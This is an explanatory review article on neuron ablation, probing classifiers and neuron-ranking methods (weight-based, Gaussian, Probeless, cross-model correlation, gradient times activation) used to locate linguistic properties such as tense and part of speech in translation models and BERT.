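# Neuron ablation and retraining as tests of where linguistic properties are encoded in neural language models

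## What the tests are meant to find out

Neuron ablation means removing selected neurons from a trained neural network, usually by holding their values at zero, to see what the network can no longer do. Researchers who study language and translation models combine it with retraining a small classifier on the neurons that remain. They use both techniques to find where a model encodes linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, a verb's tense or a noun's number. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, write that knowing this may allow some control over a model's output and may help to make models smaller.

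When an English-to-French translation model processes a sentence beginning "Supports the efforts of the Libyan authorities", it computes a list of 2,000 numbers for the word "Supports". A researcher may want to know which of them encode that the word is a present-tense verb. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) found a candidate in number 1902, which is high and positive for "Supports" and strongly negative for "misappropriated", a past form later in the same sentence.

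In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) found a neuron in an English-Arabic model that seems to track verb tense. It is positive on "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative on "published" and "held". But it is also weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", so it partly tracks the ending "-s". Spelling cannot be the whole explanation, since the neuron is negative on "held" as well as "published", and "held" has no "-ed". Even a neuron that matched tense perfectly would not show whether the other 1,999 neurons contain the same information, or whether the translation depends on it.

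### Neurons, layers and two kinds of model

A neural language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The model recomputes this vector several times, once in each layer. In this literature, a neuron is one dimension of such a vector, and its activation is the value of that dimension for a particular word.

Both of the translation models above are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time, combining each word's vector with the hidden state from the previous word to produce a new hidden state. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second pass from right to left. The 2,000 numbers in the example come from two layers, each with two directions and 500 neurons per direction. The encoder is the half of a translation model that processes the source sentence, and the decoder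 produces the translation from the encoder's hidden states.

In a recurrent encoder, zeroing a neuron while the encoder is still running also affects the hidden states of later words. Bau and colleagues avoided this by running the whole encoder first, then zeroing the chosen neurons in every source word's hidden state before the decoder started.

In each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, an attention block brings information from other words into a word's vector, without passing a hidden state from word to word. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block) processes each word's vector separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result to the original length. Each block adds its result to its input vector. In the base version of BERT, a transformer Google researchers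 released in 2018, the output of a layer has 768 neurons and the inside of each MLP block has 3,072.

Zeroing a neuron in a layer's output removes everything that the blocks up to that layer have added to that coordinate, while zeroing a neuron inside an MLP block removes one contribution of that block. A finding about one kind of neuron therefore does not carry over to the other. Studies also differ in how many layers they cover. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, count 13 layers of 768 neurons each in BERT and in each of two related transformers, or 9,984 neurons per word when all layers are joined. The method does not depend on the architecture. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applies it to the recurrent model ELMo, a transformer variant of ELMo, BERT and XLNet.

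### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a linguistic property from a model's activations. To build one for tense, a researcher takes sentences with labelled verbs, runs them through the model and records the vector of each verb. The researcher then fits the classifier to pairs of vectors and labels and measures its accuracy on words that were not in the training set. The language model stays fixed throughout. Most of the probes in neuron studies are linear, and assign a label l to a word with the vector z with the probability

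P(l | z) = exp(θ_l · z) / Σ exp(θ_k · z), where the sum runs over all labels k.

Here θ_l is a list of weights, one for each neuron. Training adjusts these weights to raise the probability of the correct labels. A neuron with a large weight strongly influences the prediction.

A probe's high accuracy means little without a baseline. Dalvi and colleagues' probe for English parts of speech reached 93.5 percent accuracy on the translation model, but giving each word its most frequent tag reaches 91.6 percent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a significant amount of information even from models with random weights.

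A probe may also memorize individual words. If "supports" occurs often in the training data, the classifier can learn that this word is a present-tense verb without learning to recognize tense in general. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on labels assigned at random to each word type, which it can learn only by memorizing. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real property minus the accuracy on the random labels. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Pimentel and colleagues instead argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Calling a property "encoded" therefore always means that some particular kind of probe can recover it.

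### Localized, distributed and redundant

Information is localized when a few neurons carry it. Suppose neuron 7 is +1 for every present-tense verb and −1 for every past-tense verb, and the other neurons have nothing to do with tense. Neuron 7 is then enough to tell a verb's tense. Real cases are less clear-cut. Bau and colleagues scored neurons on how well they detect words inside parentheses, using F1, a measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1. In one of their English-Spanish models, the best neuron scored 0.72 and the second-best 0.26. In one of the English-French models, the two best neurons scored 0.37 and 0.35. A property can be more localized in one model than in another, even when the models have the same design.

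Information is distributed when many neurons each carry a little of it. Suppose each of 100 neurons has an average value above zero in the present tense and below zero in the past, by a fifth of the size of its random variation. A guess at the tense based on one neuron would be right about 58 percent of the time. A guess based on the average of all 100 would be right about 98 percent of the time, if their variations are independent. Dalvi and colleagues place nouns near the distributed end of the scale, with several dozen relevant neurons, and the names of months near the localized end, with a couple.

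Information can also be redundant. Suppose neurons 7 and 300 both take the value +1 for the present tense and −1 for the past. Each carries all the information about tense, so either can be removed without losing it. The information is neither confined to one place nor spread thinly across neurons. A researcher would be wrong to call tense localized because a probe needs only one neuron, or distributed because tense is still recoverable after zeroing neuron 7. Information can be both redundant and distributed, as in the example with 100 neurons, where any 50 still give the right answer about 92 percent of the time.

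Redundancy seems to be common. Durrani and colleagues found many subsets of neurons with the same information in the transformers they examined. Ablation can also detect redundancy. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units singly and in pairs from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Removing a pair did more damage than the two single removals added together. Two copies of the same information would produce this pattern, because the loss appears only when both are gone, but other interactions between two units could produce it too.

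### Three questions

Saying that tense "is in" a group of neurons combines three claims: these neurons encode tense, no other neurons do, and the model uses them. A probe that predicts tense well from the group does not establish all three.

A neuron can encode a property without being the only one that does, and without the model using it. Suppose neurons 7 and 300 are copies that both carry the tense of the verb, but the decoder gives weight only to neuron 7. A probe on neuron 300 alone predicts tense without error, so neuron 300 encodes it. A new probe trained on all neurons except 300 does equally well, so neuron 300 is not the only one that encodes tense. If the researcher then zeroes neuron 300 inside the translation model, the output does not change. Both probes would give the same results for neuron 7, so only zeroing each neuron inside the model would distinguish the two.

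Masking and probe retraining test encoding, while model ablation tests use. Masking zeroes all of a trained probe's inputs except a chosen set of neurons and measures what the probe can still predict. Probe retraining trains a new probe on only the chosen neurons. When these are the neurons that a ranking puts last, retraining also shows whether only the top-ranked neurons carry the property. Model ablation zeroes neurons inside the language or translation model itself. It can have no effect even when the model uses the ablated neuron. For example, if the decoder drew on both copies and either one sufficed, zeroing neuron 7 would change nothing.

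Belinkov explains that a probe cannot show whether a model uses a property, because the probe is trained after the model and its predictions don't involve the model's own task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this by training models on data in which every example had the same value of a property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. However, Lovering and colleagues found that the more easily a probe extracts a property, the more the model's predictions tend to agree with it. Finding that a model encodes a property is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

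Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of individual neurons in multilingual BERT. One ranking gave probes the highest accuracy, but a different one selected the neurons whose alteration most affected the model's output. The neurons that encode a property only partly overlapped with those the model uses for it.

### Perplexity and BLEU

To measure what a model loses under ablation, researchers need a score for its normal work. For language models this is usually perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word; Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example of "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely continuation and "refrigerator" is not. Perplexity summarizes how much probability the model gave to the words that actually came. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to w_N,

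perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ).

The expression inside the brackets is the average loss per token. If a model gives three successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Because of the exponential, an increase of 0.69 in the average loss doubles the perplexity, whatever its starting value.

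BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human reference translation. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and the n-gram precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with repeated n-grams counting no more often than they do there. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n from 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

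BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r,

where c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was sure of. An output of six words against a reference of eight has a penalty of about 0.72. Papers usually multiply the score by 100, and they compute it over a whole test set.

If the reference is "the committee supports the efforts of the authorities" and the output has "supported" instead of "supports", the precisions for sequences of one to four words are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5. The brevity penalty is 1, and BLEU is 59.5. One wrong tense lowers the score by about 40 points because every longer sequence containing the wrong word also fails to match the reference. But "refrigerator" in the same position would also score 59.5, so a fall in BLEU alone is not enough to identify which property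 a model has lost.

### Lesions, and a doubt about single units

Ablation came into this field from neuroscience, where researchers damage neural tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. Meyes and colleagues cite work on cats in which removing certain neurons in the visual cortex revealed their role in the development of ocular dominance, the preference of cortical cells for one eye. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, point out that researchers can delete a single artificial neuron with a precision that neuroscientists cannot match.

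Language researchers modelled their tests on *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). A "single direction" is the activation of one unit or of a weighted combination of units. The study covered three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and a 50-layer network for the large ImageNet collection. In the convolutional networks, which slide filters over the image, a "unit" was the whole grid of outputs from one filter. Morcos and colleagues set the activation of one unit after another to zero in each network and recorded how accuracy declined. They also tried fixing units at their average activation, which reduced accuracy more than zero did in the CIFAR-10 networks, so the choice of replacement value affects the result.

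Networks that had memorized randomly assigned labels broke down sooner as units were switched off than networks that had learned real ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, protected the memorizing networks only up to the fraction of units switched off in training. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a network can withstand dropout by copying information into a few other directions, and that training does not favor more copies than dropout requires.

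Their best-known result concerns units that respond to one class of image. They measured class selectivity (unrelated to the selectivity of a probe) as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest its average for all others. If such units did most of the work, their removal should hurt most. In the digit network the correlation between class selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and in the CIFAR-10 networks it was negative, at −0.428. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the study of highly selective units may mislead.

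Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They took a network that sorts scenes into 365 classes and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, as the earlier study would suggest, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing the ten most important units for a class cut accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. The two studies are compatible because an average over all classes hides large losses in a few. BLEU and perplexity are also averages, so they can hide losses in the same way.

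It is uncertain how far the original doubt applies to language. Tense is an intermediate feature that helps a translation model choose the right words, not a class the model has to output, and Morcos and colleagues state that they did not measure selectivity for features. Dalvi and colleagues still adopted their zeroing method and applied it to both the probe and the translation model.

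## How neurons are ranked before any are removed

Researchers usually choose which neurons to remove by ranking all the neurons of a layer or a model from most to least relevant, then removing or keeping the first 10, 50 or 100. The outcome depends on the ranking as well as on the model. If a probe still predicts tense without the top 50 neurons, tense may be encoded across many neurons or redundantly, or the ranking may have missed the neurons that carry it.

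### Why nobody tries every set of neurons

Researchers cannot find the best set of 50 neurons by training a probe on every possible set, because the 768 neurons of a BERT layer's output make about 10^79 such sets. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* that the number of sets of all sizes, 2^768, far exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Finding the best set is also NP-hard, which puts it in a class of problems for which no efficient general method is known.

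Greedy search takes less compute because it adds one neuron at a time and never drops one. The researcher trains 768 probes on one neuron each and keeps the best neuron, then trains 767 probes on that neuron plus one other, and so on. Fifty steps still take 37,175 probes (768 + 767 + … + 719) for a single property. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, consider this impractical when each probe is a neural network.

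Sometimes no ranking, even one found with unlimited computing power, can put the best set of neurons first at every set size. Suppose neuron a is tense plus strong random noise, neuron b is the same noise without tense, and neuron c is tense plus weak noise of its own. The best single neuron for predicting tense is c, but the best pair is a and b, because subtracting b from a leaves tense exactly. A ranking that puts c first therefore cannot have the best pair in its first two places.

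### Ranking by the weights of a probe

Dalvi and colleagues train a single linear probe on all neurons at once and read the ranking off its weights θ. They call this Linguistic Correlation Analysis. Training minimizes

L(θ) = −Σ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ |θ| + λ₂ · Σ θ²

where the first sum runs over the words in the training data and the other two over all the weights. The first term measures the probe's prediction error. The second and third terms, known as the L1 and L2 penalties, grow with the size of the weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength. Statisticians call this combination an elastic net.

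The L1 penalty tends to produce probes that use few neurons. It rises by the same amount for every unit of weight, even when the weight is near zero, so a neuron that improves the predictions only slightly ends up with a weight of zero. The L2 penalty tends to spread the weight among neurons that carry the same information. If two identical neurons together have to supply a weight of 4, the L2 penalty is 4² = 16 when one neuron has all the weight and 2² + 2² = 8 when they share it evenly. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases. Dalvi and colleagues use both penalties because they expect a network to contain single specialized neurons as well as groups that work together.

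To rank neurons for one label, they sort the weights by absolute value, since a large negative weight counts against a label as strongly as a large positive weight counts for it. Most tasks have several labels, however, and need a single ranking for all of them. The algorithm therefore sets a threshold, such as 50 percent, and finds for each label the smallest group of top neurons that holds this share of the label's total absolute weight. It then raises the threshold step by step and adds the new neurons to the end of the list. Here is an example with four neurons and two labels:

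| Neuron | Absolute weight for label A | Absolute weight for label B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The weights for each label add up to 10. At a threshold of 50 percent, neuron 1 is enough for label A (5 of 10) and neuron 3 is enough for label B (6 of 10), so these two are ranked first. At 80 percent, label A also needs neuron 2 and label B also needs neuron 4, so these two come next. The real algorithm starts at 1 percent and moves in small steps, so neuron 2 would join the ranking just above 50 percent and neuron 4 just above 60.

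Antverg and Belinkov rank neurons by mean absolute weight instead, giving the order 3, 1, 2, 4. They object that the original algorithm takes the same number of neurons for every label. If ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another, the first ten places include five neurons for each label, so three irrelevant neurons outrank five relevant ones. The problem is milder than this example suggests, because Dalvi and colleagues' published pseudocode selects neurons that cover the same share of each label's total weight, rather than the same number of neurons. But even when no neuron encodes a label well, the neurons with the largest weights for that label still rank near the top.

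The strength of the penalties also affects the ranking. In Dalvi and colleagues' test on English parts of speech, setting λ₁ to 0.001 lowered the probe's accuracy from 94.0 to 82.8 percent, while the same value for λ₂ alone left it at 93.7. They settled on 0.00001 for both, at 93.4 percent. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* replaces this manual choice with a score:

S = 0.5 · (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 · (A_free − A_λ)

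A_top and A_bottom are the accuracies of the trained probe when it receives only the top or only the bottom 20 percent of neurons. A_free is the accuracy of a probe without penalties, and A_λ is the accuracy with the penalties being considered. Penalties score highest when they produce a large gap between A_top and A_bottom and reduce accuracy only slightly. This is somewhat circular, because researchers later also treat a large gap between top and bottom neurons as evidence that the ranking is correct.

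### Why a large weight need not mean much information

A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, so the size of the weight depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose one neuron takes the values +1 and −1 for present and past, and another takes +0.1 and −0.1. They carry the same information, but the second needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Its weight can therefore exaggerate its importance, unless the probe is trained with a penalty on large weights, which may leave the neuron with almost no weight. Dividing every neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training would remove this difference in scale.

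Even after rescaling, correlated neurons can rank too low. If two identical neurons split a weight of 4 equally, each has a weight of 2, and both rank below a less informative neuron with a weight of 3. A neuron can also rank too high. In the example with neurons a, b and c, neuron b contains no information about tense on its own, but a probe that uses a and b gives b as large a weight as a, with the opposite sign, because b cancels the noise.

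Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also suspect that weight-based rankings are sensitive to correlation between neurons, to their variance and to the penalties. This sensitivity also affects the finding that nouns are more distributed than names of months, because Dalvi and colleagues measured distribution by counting how many top neurons hold 25 percent of a label's total weight. A stronger L2 penalty would spread the weight over more neurons and make the same property look more distributed.

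### Ranking by what a set of neurons can predict

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues rank neurons by the predictions they make possible. They return to greedy search, but with a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of a property, such as past tense, they estimate the average vector μ_v of the words with that value and the covariance matrix Σ_v, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. They assume that the vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution N with this mean and covariance. The probability of the value v for a word with the vector h is then

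P(v | h) = p(v) · N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ p(v′) · N(h; μ_v′, Σ_v′)

where p(v) is the frequency of the value, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values v′.

The Gaussian probe can be restricted to any set of neurons without new training. A probe for neurons 7 and 300 keeps only entries 7 and 300 of each average and the matching rows and columns of each covariance matrix. This makes greedy search practical. At each step, the search adds the neuron that most increases the log-probability of the correct values on words outside the training data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues continued the search to 50 neurons in the final layer of multilingual BERT. For English, the first two neurons largely separated past from present tense.

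This probe can also detect differences that a linear probe misses. If a neuron stays near zero in the past tense and takes large positive or negative values in the present, its variance differs between the tenses even if its average is the same. But the method can overlook neurons that do not fit the Gaussian assumption. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe did not favor two dimensions of fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese. They found the pair only by modeling the data with a different distribution.

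Unlike a ranking by weights, greedy search puts an exact copy of neuron 7 near the bottom of the list once neuron 7 has been chosen, because the copy adds nothing. This helps when the aim is to find a small set of neurons that predicts tense well, but when the aim is to remove tense, taking out the top neurons leaves the copy in place. The search can also miss good combinations. With neurons a, b and c, it chooses c first, then a, and completes the perfect pair only when it adds b third.

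Stańczak and colleagues kept greedy search but dropped the Gaussian assumption. They train one linear probe on many randomly drawn sets of neurons, setting the neurons outside the set to zero each time, so that the same weights work reasonably well for any set. Ideally, training would maximize

Σ log [ Σ p(C) · P(lᵢ | h_C) ]

where the outer sum runs over the training words, the inner sum over all sets of neurons C, and h_C is the word's vector with every neuron outside C at zero. The inner sum has 2^768 terms for BERT. Stańczak and colleagues therefore maximize a lower bound on it, which they estimate from five random sets at a time. In one version, an independent draw decides whether each neuron belongs to the set. In the other, they draw the size of the set first, so that small and large sets are equally common.

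They tested the method on 29 combinations of language and grammatical property in multilingual BERT. In general, it extracted more information from a given set of neurons than either the Gaussian probe or a linear probe trained only on complete vectors. It was also much faster than training a new probe for every set. For English number, the simpler version took minutes at most, while greedy search with retraining took several hours.

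### Ranking by differences between averages

Antverg and Belinkov introduced a ranking that needs no probe and called it Probeless. For each label z, they compute the average vector q(z) of all words with that label. The score of neuron j is the sum of the differences between these averages over all pairs of labels:

r_j = Σ |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|

With two labels, a neuron's score is the distance between its average activations for each label. A neuron that averages 0.8 on singular words and 0.2 on plural words scores 0.6. With more labels, a neuron scores highly if it separates many of them. The method only requires averaging, subtracting and sorting, with no penalties to adjust.

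Two neurons with identical activations always receive the same Probeless score, so a researcher who removes the top neurons is likely to remove both. But the score ignores how much a neuron's values vary within each label. A neuron with averages of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 20 scores 2, although its values for the two labels overlap almost completely. A neuron with averages of −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores only 1, although it separates the labels nearly perfectly.

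### Ranking by agreement between models

All the methods so far need words with linguistic labels. Bau and colleagues wanted to rank neurons without labels. They assumed that models trained separately on similar tasks learn similar things, so a neuron with a counterpart in other models is probably important. They trained 18 models, three to translate English into each of five languages and three to only copy English sentences, and compared the 500 neurons in the top encoder layer of each. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so neuron 464 in one model need not correspond to neuron 464 in another. To find counterparts, they ran the same text through two models and calculated the correlation ρ between the activations of each neuron in one and each neuron in the other.

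The MaxCorr score of neuron i is its strongest correlation with any neuron j in any other model m′. For MinCorr, they find its strongest correlation within each of the other models and take the lowest of these:

MaxCorr(i) = max over m′ and j of |ρ(i, j)|

MinCorr(i) = min over m′ of ( max over j of |ρ(i, j)| )

A neuron ranks high on MaxCorr if at least one other model has a close counterpart, and high on MinCorr only if every other model has one. In the English-Arabic model, for example, the strongest correlations that Bau and colleagues list for the tense neuron give it a MaxCorr score of 0.69, from an English-French model, and a MinCorr score of 0.03, from one of the copying models. A model that only copies needs tense information less, so including such models lowers the MinCorr ranking of tense neurons.

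The English-French correlation is −0.69, so the French counterpart tends to be high where the Arabic one is low. Reversing the sign doesn't change the information, so the formulas use absolute values. Dalvi and colleagues use nearly the same method, comparing three models per language pair, but their formula has no absolute value and would miss a counterpart whose sign is reversed.

A neuron's information may also be spread over many neurons in another model. If a neuron equals the average of ten independent neurons elsewhere, its correlation with each of them is only about 0.32, although the ten together determine it completely. The LinReg method accounts for this by using linear regression to predict each neuron from all the neurons of another model. It ranks neurons by mean squared error, lowest first.

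SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) looks for shared information that is distributed across neurons in both models. It first reduces each model's activations to the dimensions that account for 99 percent of the variance. It then finds weighted combinations of neurons in one model that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other. It ranks these combinations, called directions, rather than individual neurons. Removing one direction changes many neurons slightly, so the number of directions removed can't be compared with the number of neurons removed.

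MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg rank neurons by their presumed importance to translation, which need not match their relevance to a linguistic property. In one English-Spanish model, eight of the top ten neurons by MinCorr depend mainly on a word's position in the sentence, which accounts for more than 60 percent of each neuron's variance. Seven of the top ten by LinReg depend mainly on which word is being processed. The best English-Spanish neuron for detecting parentheses ranked 8th by MaxCorr, 21st by LinReg and 43rd by MinCorr.

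### Ranking by gradient times activation

Recent work on large language models often scores neurons by their estimated effect on a particular prediction. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, apply such a score to neurons inside the MLP blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. For a text x, let ŷ be the next token that the model considers most likely and h the activation of a neuron at the last position. The score is

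a = | h · ∂ log p(ŷ | x) / ∂h |

The derivative, or gradient, measures how much the log-probability of ŷ changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by h estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. If h is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, zeroing the neuron should lower the log-probability by about 0.6, leaving the token with 55 percent of its former probability. One forward and one backward pass produce this estimate for every neuron at once, whereas real ablation needs a separate run for each.

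The estimate is exact only if the neuron's effect is linear. It fails when two neurons carry the same information and either one is enough. A small change in one of them then makes almost no difference, so its gradient is close to zero, and both neurons receive low scores. Each score also applies to a single prediction, so to rank neurons for a property such as grammatical number, a researcher has to average the scores over many texts in which the next word depends on number.

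Shilov and colleagues checked the score against neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already identified in layer 18 of the same model as performing addition. They averaged the score over 256 prompts of each type and took the top 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. These included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

They also compared several scores by grouping neurons that repeatedly scored highly together and testing the groups by ablation. A prompt counted as explained if, in at least one layer, removing a group changed the prediction and keeping the group and little else preserved it. Groups based on gradient times activation explained 9.94 percent of prompts, those based on the gradient alone 6.31 percent, and those based on activation alone 2.72 percent. Groups with randomly shuffled neurons explained 2.91 percent, so selecting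 neurons by activation alone did no better than chance. The comparison somewhat favors the gradient scores, because they approximate the effects of the ablations used in the test.

### How far the rankings agree

Antverg and Belinkov compared the Gaussian ranking, Probeless and their own version of the weight-based ranking in multilingual BERT. They measured how many of the top 100 neurons the rankings shared. Two random sets of 100 would share about 13 neurons (100 · 100 / 768), and three would share about 1.7. In all 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the three methods had more neurons in common than chance predicts. This is a modest result, since three shared neurons out of 100 would exceed chance. The weight-based ranking and Probeless usually overlapped most, which Antverg and Belinkov attribute to the fact that both are designed to find neurons that separate the labels.

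The MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg rankings agree more clearly at the top. In the English-Spanish model, neurons 464, 342 and 260 appear in all three top tens, whereas random rankings would have almost no overlap. By contrast, Dalvi and colleagues found that their cross-model ranking shared fewer than five of its top 50 neurons with single-model rankings based on a neuron's variance or distance from the mean.

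A multilingual model also lets researchers compare a method's rankings across languages. With Probeless, the rankings for number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons in layer 7. The Gaussian ranking showed almost no such consistency. Greedy search could explain this if several groups of neurons encode number and the search happens to choose a different group in each language. But Stańczak and colleagues, who also searched greedily in multilingual BERT, found a strong overlap between languages, especially for number and gender. The Gaussian assumption may therefore be part of the reason.

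## Zeroing the inputs of a trained classifier

Masking is the quickest way to test a ranking because it needs no new training. The researcher takes the probe that produced the ranking and sets some of its inputs to zero. If the ranking is good, the probe should still label most words correctly when it keeps only the top neurons, and should fail when it keeps only the bottom ones.

For a model with 2,000 neurons and a cut-off of 10 percent, the researcher trains a linear probe on all 2,000 neurons and ranks them by the probe's weights. The researcher then records the model's vector for each word in a set of test sentences, keeps the values of the 200 top-ranked neurons, and sets the other 1,800 to zero. The probe labels these vectors without being retrained, and its accuracy is the score of the top 10 percent. Keeping the 200 lowest-ranked neurons instead gives the score of the bottom 10 percent.

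The zeros are applied after the language model has run, so they change only the probe's sums. A neuron set to zero adds nothing to those sums, whatever its weight.

### Results for recurrent models

Dalvi and colleagues ran this test on LSTM models that translate from English to French, French to English and German to English. They also tested language models trained on the source side of the same texts. The language models processed text in one direction only, while the translation encoders processed it in both.

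For the probes, they drew 20,000 source sentences at random from the translation training data and tested on 4,000 sentences from the official test sets. Automatic taggers supplied the labels for parts of speech and morphology, so the accuracies measure agreement with a tagger that makes errors of its own. Semantic tags, which mark a word as a location or a month, for example, were available only for English. For these, the probes had 42,000 training sentences and 12,000 test sentences. Some of the accuracies, in percent, are:

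| Model and property | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English parts of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 74.2 | 20.7 |
| Translation, German parts of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 88.2 | 15.7 |
| Translation, French morphology | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 56.3 | 24.3 |
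| Language model, English parts of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 72.4 | 24.7 |

Accuracy is higher with the top neurons than with the bottom neurons in all 12 combinations of model and property, and Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the ranking is correct. With only the bottom 10 percent of neurons, the English part-of-speech probe has an accuracy of 15.8 percent, little better than the 14.3 percent it had with the strongest penalties that Dalvi and colleagues tried. Under those penalties, presumably all its weights were zero and it gave every word the same tag.

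But this failure is largely a result of how the neurons are ranked. The bottom neurons have the smallest weights, so a probe that receives only these inputs computes almost the same scores for every word, however much information the neurons carry. In the German translation model, accuracy stays at about 15.7 percent whether the probe receives the bottom 10, 15 or 20 percent of neurons, as expected if those weights are close to zero. A new probe trained on the bottom 10 percent of neurons for English parts of speech reaches 80.6 percent accuracy. The 15.8 percent accuracy therefore reflects the old probe's weights and is weak evidence of what the neurons encode.

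The scores of the top neurons are better evidence. If a probe labels 84.1 percent of words correctly from the top 20 percent of neurons, those neurons must encode at least enough information to reach that accuracy. However, the masked probe is less accurate than giving each word its most frequent tag, which labels 91.6 percent correctly.

French morphology shows how fragile a masked probe can be. Its labels are finer than parts of speech, distinguishing, for example, a third-person singular future verb from a third-person plural one. Accuracy with the top 10 percent of neurons is only 8 points higher than with the bottom 10 percent. Morphology may be more distributed, but a large set of labels could produce the same result. The correct label has to outscore all the others, so the more labels there are, the more easily missing inputs can change which one scores highest.

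Masking is also an unreliable way to compare models. With masking, the gap between the top and bottom 10 percent of neurons, averaged over the part-of-speech and semantic tests, is 45 points in the translation models and 26 in the language models. But the language models had the larger gap when Dalvi and colleagues retrained the probes, so a smaller gap under masking may not mean that a model distributes the information more evenly.

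### A random fifth of the neurons

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* adds a random set of neurons as a control to the comparison of top- and bottom-ranked neurons. For BERT, it reports accuracy with the top 20 percent, the bottom 20 percent and a random 20 percent of the 9,984 neurons in all layers, averaged over three runs.

One of its tasks is to predict CCG supertags (from combinatory categorial grammar), which describe how a word combines with its neighbors. The supertag of "the", for instance, is NP/N, meaning that it takes a noun on its right and forms a noun phrase. There are 1,272 supertags in the data, against 44 parts of speech. Chunking, another of the tasks, means marking where phrases begin and continue. The table gives accuracies in percent, along with the strengths of the L1 and L2 penalties, λ₁ and λ₂:

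| Property | λ₁ | λ₂ | All | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.001 | 0.01 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Semantic tags | 0.001 | 0.01 | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Chunking | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| CCG supertags | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 |

The ranking clearly affects how well the probe predicts parts of speech. A random fifth of the neurons contains, on average, only a fifth of those with large weights, which is far too few for the probe to work. For supertags, however, a random fifth does almost as well as the top fifth. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because a complex task leads the network to distribute the information more widely.

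The supertag result shows that BERT also encodes supertags outside the top fifth of neurons, since the probe can correctly label 59.1 percent of words from the bottom fifth. Otherwise, it is weak evidence about location. The ranking may have missed the most informative neurons, in which case a random set would do nearly as well even if supertags were localized. The L1 penalty is also 100 times weaker for supertags than for parts of speech, and the L2 penalty is 10,000 times weaker. A weaker L1 penalty leaves more neurons with nonzero weights, so a random fifth is more likely to include enough of them.

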